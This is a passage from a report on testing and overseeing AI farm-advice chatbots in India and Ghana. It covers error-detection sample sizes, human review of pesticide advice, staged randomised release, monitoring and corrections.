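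Rare errors get through because the sets are small. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous dose in one answer in 1,000. The chance that a test as long as the AIEP project's, with 114 questions, would turn up even one is

1 − 0.999¹¹⁴ = 11%

Testers would need to ask about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance. An agronomist who spent five minutes on each answer would need 250 hours to review them all.

Local errors are even harder to catch. Kisan Sarathi, the Indian service in which human experts answer farmers, covers 768 districts. One question about each of ten crops in every district would make 7,680 questions, which would take 640 hours to grade at five minutes each. An expert at a desk also can't see whether the nearest shop stocks the recommended product, and lack of stock was a common obstacle for the AIEP users whom Collis and colleagues describe.

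Testers can do better by choosing questions based on risk, for example asking all 3,000 about pesticide doses. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, also recommends "red teaming", in which testers try to make the chatbot fail. Red teaming finds weak spots quickly but can't show how often farmers will run into them.

Weather forecasts are easier to test than advice on pests, because they can be checked against past weather. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* describes how researchers compared seven models over nearly 60 monsoon seasons before India texted forecasts to farmers in 2025. No similar archive exists for pest advice.

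J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* advises funders to ask for error rates and counts of unsafe answers before requiring a trial of the effect on farmers. Precision Development considers such a trial, or another rigorous impact evaluation, essential before any chatbot is offered to large numbers of people. India launched Bharat-VISTAAR without waiting for such an evaluation.

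Tests also need to be repeated. The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, argues for continuous assessment because the model, the product and the way people use it all keep changing. An operator that changes its language model would have to run the 3,000 dose questions again. Automatic scoring makes this affordable if agronomists read only the answers that fail and a sample of the rest.

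### Human review in Ghana

*Pezego-HITL* gives the most detailed account of a service in which people check AI advice before farmers receive it:

1. The farmer photographs the pest or the damage and assigns the report to an extension officer through the app.
2. Software looks up registered pesticides in a database, and a language model drafts advice from the results.
3. A further automatic check compares the draft with the rules on products, doses and the crop's stage of growth.
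4. The officer approves the draft or edits it.
5. The farmer gets the advice and can phone the officer.

Officers reviewed 135 reports during training sessions. They approved 102 drafts unchanged, edited 14 without altering the substance, and corrected the other 19, or 14%. Sixteen of the 19 corrections concerned the choice or dose of a pesticide. The officer often added a brand sold locally or an exact dilution, such as 30 to 40 ml per knapsack sprayer. The 14% is therefore not a rate of dangerous mistakes, though a farmer who isn't given a dilution would have to guess it.

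Nobody independently graded the 116 drafts that officers accepted, so the study can't show how many errors they missed. In its survey, 47% of the 30 officers said they had noticed at least one mistake. The study misinterprets this as officers noticing mistakes in nearly half of the cases.

Even imperfect review may be much better than what farmers had before. Two-thirds of the 36 farmers surveyed had previously bought sprays from a shop without advice. The survey is weak evidence about farmers who use the app unaided, because the sample is tiny and these farmers had used the app around training and demonstration sessions.

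### How many reviewers a chatbot would need

Ghanaian officers support an average of 1,481 farmers each, though a few officers with far more farmers raise the average. If every farmer sent one report a month, an officer with the average load would have 67 to review each working day. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 5.6 hours a day, on top of farm visits.

India's Kisan Sarathi has 4,767 scientists in its network and has handled 1.921 million questions since July 2021, according to IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026). That is about 400 questions per scientist in almost five years, or seven a month. (The real workload is probably less even, since staff at local farm science centres answer questions too.)

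Bharat-VISTAAR handled 7.2 million questions in about five months. If the same scientists had reviewed every answer, each would have had about 300 a month, or 14 every working day. That would have taken each of them a little over an hour a day, which is heavy but not impossible. In total, the reviewing would have been full-time work for about 700 people.

Reviewing would become unmanageable as the service grew. If a tenth of India's landowning farmers used Bharat-VISTAAR as heavily as its present 300,000 users do, the operator would need more than 25,000 full-time reviewers, about an eighth of the extension agents that Pethe counts in India. Operators' published figures also make planning difficult. IFPRI's *Grounding AI in practice* reports that FarmerChat answered over 200 million queries from 165,000 farmers in a year, which is probably a mistake because it would mean an average of more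 than three queries per farmer per day.

Review also takes away the speed that makes chatbots attractive. Before the Ghanaian app, 87% of the officers took at least two hours to give a farmer a recommendation. An AI draft shortens the work, but the farmer still has to wait for the officer to check her phone.

An operator could send only the riskiest answers to a person for review. If 5% of Bharat-VISTAAR's questions were about doses (an invented share), 35 full-time reviewers could handle them at the service's present size. The chatbot would answer all other questions immediately. But software would have to recognise every dose question, and it could miss one that was misheard.

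The Ghanaian system saves work by storing approved answers and reusing them when the crop, pest and growth stage match and the location and description are similar enough. In a simulation of 1,240 reports, it reused stored answers in 59.6% of cases. *Pezego-HITL* doesn't make clear whether an officer would review reused answers. If not, one mistaken approval could give many farmers with armyworm the same wrong dose, although a single correction would fix the stored answer for everyone.

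### Why reviewers approve by habit

If 2% of a chatbot's drafts are wrong, a reviewer who approves them all unread is right 98% of the time. As the chatbot improves, she sees fewer errors and has less reason to look for them.

The best recent evidence comes from people solving puzzles, not from extension officers. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected 20% of an AI assistant's faulty advice, or 42% when they had money at stake and immediate feedback. If a chatbot drafted 10,000 answers and 200 were wrong, reviewers with the same rejection rates would let 160 wrong answers through, or 116 with money at stake and immediate feedback. Agronomists should do better because they know the subject, but reviewers with a long queue may do worse. The Ghanaian officers worked in training sessions, where people tend to be careful.

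An operator could measure this by mixing drafts with known mistakes into the queue and counting how many each reviewer catches. Telling reviewers at once about any they miss would give them the feedback that helped in the experiments. Reviewing the planted drafts takes some of their time, and the operator must make sure that none reaches a farmer. Nobody seems to have tried this method with farm advice.

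### Releasing advice by lot

An operator that can't reach every farmer at once has to choose who gets the advice first. If it chooses at random, the farmers still waiting form a comparison group, and the operator can find out whether the advice helps or harms.

Precision Development (PxD) has often tested messages this way. Its *Rwanda Soil Health Trial 2019* describes a campaign with One Acre Fund that covered 99,539 farmers. The researchers randomly assigned farmer groups to receive the same message for everyone texted, different messages for different members, or no messages. Within the groups that got messages, they randomly assigned a quarter of the farmers to receive two texts, a quarter four texts and half none. The texts raised lime purchases by 0.9 percentage points, from 7.6%. Farmers who got no texts but whose neighbours did may also have bought slightly more, though that estimate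 is imprecise.

PxD's *Weather Forecast Dissemination 2024* shows that the same method works on a national scale. That year the Indian government texted forecasts to 9.45 million farmers in five states. To keep a comparison group, the organisers withheld the forecast of total rainfall from between 1,000 and 2,000 farmers in each of 39 districts. This reduced the forecast's reach by less than 1%, since at most 78,000 farmers went without it and 8.6 million received it.

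The organisers of a trial in Telangana randomly assigned sub-districts to have either 30% or 90% of farmers receive a forecast of when the monsoon would start. Comparing the two groups could show whether advice has different effects when most people follow it, including effects on neighbours, which an ordinary trial misses. But the planned harvest survey covers farming, income and spending, and the registry entry doesn't list labourers' wages.

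The registry lists no results yet. PxD's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that 90% of farmers surveyed in the pilot found the forecasts useful for planting decisions. That figure can be collected without a comparison group, and a government can't use it to judge whether harvests improved.

In 2025 the government texted 38.8 million farmers without setting aside a comparison group. *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* (Harigaya, 2025) explains that Odisha assigned voice calls by lottery only because its phone system could not handle them all. Farmers in every block still got the texts. The researchers registered the study in October, two months after their first survey, so the registration is weaker evidence than usual that they chose their outcomes before seeing any data.

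PxD's *2025 annual impact report* set a goal of reaching more than 50 million farmers in India and Ethiopia with AI forecasts in 2026. Choosing at random which areas got the forecasts first would have cost little, and comparing each new area with those still waiting would have shown what farmers gain from them.

Staged release also limits the damage from a mistake that shows up quickly. If a text with a wrong dose goes first to 1% of 38.8 million farmers, and 2% of those who receive it act on it, about 7,800 farmers use the wrong dose instead of 776,000. Staged release protects farmers much less from a wrong seasonal forecast, because nobody knows it is wrong until the season is under way.

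### How many farmers a trial needs

The number of farmers in each group depends on the size of the loss the researchers want to detect and on how much yields vary anyway:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variation / loss)²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss. If yields typically vary by 30% from farm to farm, detecting a 10% loss takes

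2 × 7.84 × (30 / 10)² = 141 farmers per group

Detecting a 5% loss instead of a 10% loss would take four times as many farmers, 564 per group. With an 80% chance of detection, one trial in five would miss the harm. To miss a 10% loss in only one trial in twenty, researchers would need 234 farmers per group.

Neighbours share soil and rain, so ten farmers in one village give researchers less information than ten farmers in ten villages. To adjust for this, researchers multiply the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of farmers per village and *r* is the correlation between their yields. With ten farmers per village and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the trial needs about 270 farmers per group, spread over 27 villages.

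These numbers assume that everyone follows the advice. If only some do, the loss averaged over the whole group shrinks:

| Loss to a farmer who follows the advice | Share who follow it because they received it | Average loss in the group | Farmers per group | With ten per village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone | 10% | 141 | 270 |
| 5% | Everyone | 5% | 564 | 1,070 |
| 10% | 33% | 3.3% | 1,300 | 2,460 |
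| 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 353,000 | 670,000 |

In the last row, more than 7,000 farmers would lose a tenth of their harvest before a trial could detect the harm, even without the adjustment for villages. Trials are good for finding out whether a service helps on average or whether widely followed advice is bad, but poor for finding a mistake that few farmers follow or that appears in few answers. To find those mistakes, the operator has to look at the answers themselves.

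### Finding mistakes after release

Every later check depends on stored conversations. Without them, agronomists have no answers to grade and nobody can tell which farmers were told to use a wrong dose. Storage costs little, but the records contain farmers' phone numbers and details of their farms and finances, so the operator has to protect them.

Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes how Digital Green and IFPRI, CGIAR's food policy institute, are checking FarmerChat, a chatbot that Digital Green says over a million farmers now use. They watch farmers use it, study usage data and have specialists review whether the answers are correct and affordable to follow. The official results are not out yet.

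In-app ratings are cheaper, and eTrade for all recommends them. They work for problems that farmers can see, such as a confusing answer, but a farmer who can't tell that a dose is wrong may give the advice five stars.

Operators could also watch for sudden jumps in how often the adviser gives the same recommendation. Suppose a chatbot normally recommends one insecticide in 10% of its answers about pests in a district, and one week the share jumps to 60%. There may be an outbreak, or a new document or software update may have introduced a fault. An agronomist could probably tell which by reading twenty of the answers. Watching for jumps would not catch a mistake that had been there from the start, so operators could also check whether farmers with very different soils get the same fertiliser advice. None of the large services is known to run such checks.

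There also seems to be no public register of harmful farm advice. An operator in Kenya therefore has no easy way to learn about a fault found in Bihar, even if services in both places use the same translation software. Reports would be easy to write, but operators may fear embarrassment or legal claims. They would be more willing to report if the register left out their names.

### Correcting advice already sent

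No farm service appears to have publicly recalled a wrong dose or recommendation. The closest cases are new forecasts that replaced old ones.

When the 2025 monsoon stalled, the Indian government sent farmers updated forecasts every week until steady rain reached their area, according to PxD. The updates were planned, and the earlier forecasts had not been wrong. That year's phone surveys did not separate the effect of the updates from the effect of the first message.

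In 2017 the weather office in Maharashtra told farmers in Latur to stop sowing, but one farmer estimated that most of the crop was already in the ground. In 2026 the India Meteorological Department did not change its date for the monsoon's arrival in Kerala until a week after that date had passed, which was too late for anyone who had already sown.

A correction helps only the farmers who receive it before they act on the wrong advice. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 farmers a wrong dose, and 600 have sprayed by the time the operator notices. If the operator phones the other 400 and 55% answer, the same share as among Ama Krushi's rice farmers, it reaches 220, so fewer than a quarter of the 1,000 avoid the damage. Finding the mistake two days earlier would help more than wording the apology better. Farmers who got the advice from a neighbour aren't on the operator's list, so the message should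 ask people to pass it on.

Corrections may also reduce farmers' trust in a service. Coffee growers in Karnataka answered fewer calls after a false alarm, and a correction tells farmers about a mistake they might never have noticed. An operator that wants to keep its users therefore has a reason to keep quiet, unless it would have to pay for the losses. Corrections might just as well increase trust, but nobody seems to have tested this.

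A useful correction would identify the wrong advice, give the right advice, and explain what to do if the farmer has already acted. For example, a farmer who has used the wrong dose needs an instruction such as "Do not spray again, and wash the sprayer", because an updated answer in the app would not help.

### Second sources and varied suppliers

A second chatbot is a weak check on the first, because models often make the same mistakes. Checking a different kind of source, such as an official pesticide register, is more likely to reveal an invented dose.

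The Ghanaian researchers measured how much such sources help. They gave 1,240 simulated reports to several versions of the system and had a language model judge whether each answer followed the pesticide rules:

| Version | Answers that followed the rules | Time within which 95% of answers were ready |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 62% | 8.4 seconds |
| With a search of documents | 71% | 12.1 seconds |
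| With a lookup in the database | 83% | 14.8 seconds |
| With other AI agents that criticise the draft | 89% | 28.6 seconds |
| Full system, with reuse of stored answers | 94% | 12.9 seconds |

The database lookup made the biggest single difference, probably because a register records whether a product is allowed on a particular crop at a particular stage, which a search for similar text can miss. The extra wait for the critics' corrections is harder to justify on a bad rural connection.

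The exact percentages deserve less confidence. The judge and the model it judged both came from OpenAI, and models from one company tend to share mistakes. When the researchers compared the judge with the extension officers, it missed three of the 19 drafts that the officers had corrected. (By the paper's own counts, judge and officers agreed on 96% of the drafts, though it reports 92%.)

Using a second supplier for half of the farmers would limit how many people one fault could affect, but those farmers would get worse advice if the second supplier is less accurate. If the first supplier is wrong 2% of the time and the second 4%, the average error rate would rise from 2% to 3%.

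An operator can avoid this by giving everyone the better supplier's answer, using the other supplier only as a check, and having a person review every disagreement. If the suppliers' errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 5.8% of answers and both be wrong on only 0.08%. For Bharat-VISTAAR's 7.2 million questions, reviewers would have had to read about 420,000 answers, and the better supplier would have been right in two-thirds of those cases. If the second supplier repeated half of the first one's errors, 1% of all answers would be wrong without a disagreement to alert reviewers. The operator would also have to pay for two systems and keep both up to date.

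India's 2025 forecasts avoided these drawbacks by blending two suppliers' models with past rainfall data. Blending works better for numbers than for text. Averaging two rainfall estimates often gives a better estimate than either one, but averaging a right dose with a wrong one still gives a wrong dose.

### What national services document

The table covers what public documents describe. A service may use safeguards that it hasn't written about.

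| Service | Documented safeguard | Who has assessed it |
|---|---|---|
| India's 2025 monsoon texts | Tests on past seasons, weekly updates, phone surveys | The forecast's developers, Precision Development and the ministry |
| mKisan, the national text-message portal | Registered senders | No published assessment found |
| MahaVISTAAR | Searches official sources and shows them to the farmer | No published assessment found |
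| Bharat-VISTAAR | Official guidance, forecasts and prices | No specific assessment, by the government's account in August 2026 |
| Kisan Sarathi | Human experts answer | Researchers from the council whose scientists staff it |

The mKisan user manual assigns one registered user to each official post and place, and bans commercial, political and personal messages. These rules make it harder for outsiders to misuse the portal and easier to find out who sent a bad text, but they don't stop an authorised official from sending a wrong date by mistake.

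MahaVISTAAR shows where its information comes from "so farmers know they can trust it", according to the World Bank, which helped improve the chatbot. A citation helps an extension agent who can open the source document. Most farmers can't easily check it, and the Bengali tests showed that a model can name a chemical that its source doesn't support.

*Assessment of Kisan Sarathi in influencing farmers' knowledge on rabi crop practices* (Mukherjee, Padaria and colleagues, 2026) compared how farmers' knowledge changed over time with and without the service. The study was led from an institute of the Indian Council of Agricultural Research, whose scientists answer the farmers' questions. Research by colleagues can still be honest, but this study measured what farmers learned, not how often the answers were wrong. The India Meteorological Department has been less rigorous in assessing its own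 advice. Its *Voices from the Field* (2026) collects success stories and farmers' feedback, which is a poor way to find failures.

More monitoring may be coming. J-PAL's *Institutionalizing the Dissemination of Farmer-Focused Forecasts to Smallholder Farmers in India* describes a funded project to set up farmer feedback and monitoring systems for the forecasts. But in August 2026 the government said it had not assessed its AI tools' effects, and two months later the Ministry of Cooperation was publicising Bharat-VISTAAR's voice assistant, according to Indian Cooperative's *'Bharati AI' Offers One-Call Farm Advice* (2026).

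The government planned to build its 2026 monsoon forecasts with its own institutes, according to Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing*. Under that plan, it would build the forecasts, send them out and report on how well they worked. Outsiders could still check them against the rain if the weather office publicly archived every block's weekly probabilities, as the 2025 developers did with their forecasts. Chatbot operators could similarly publish a random sample of answers about doses, with farmers' details removed, for outside agronomists to grade.
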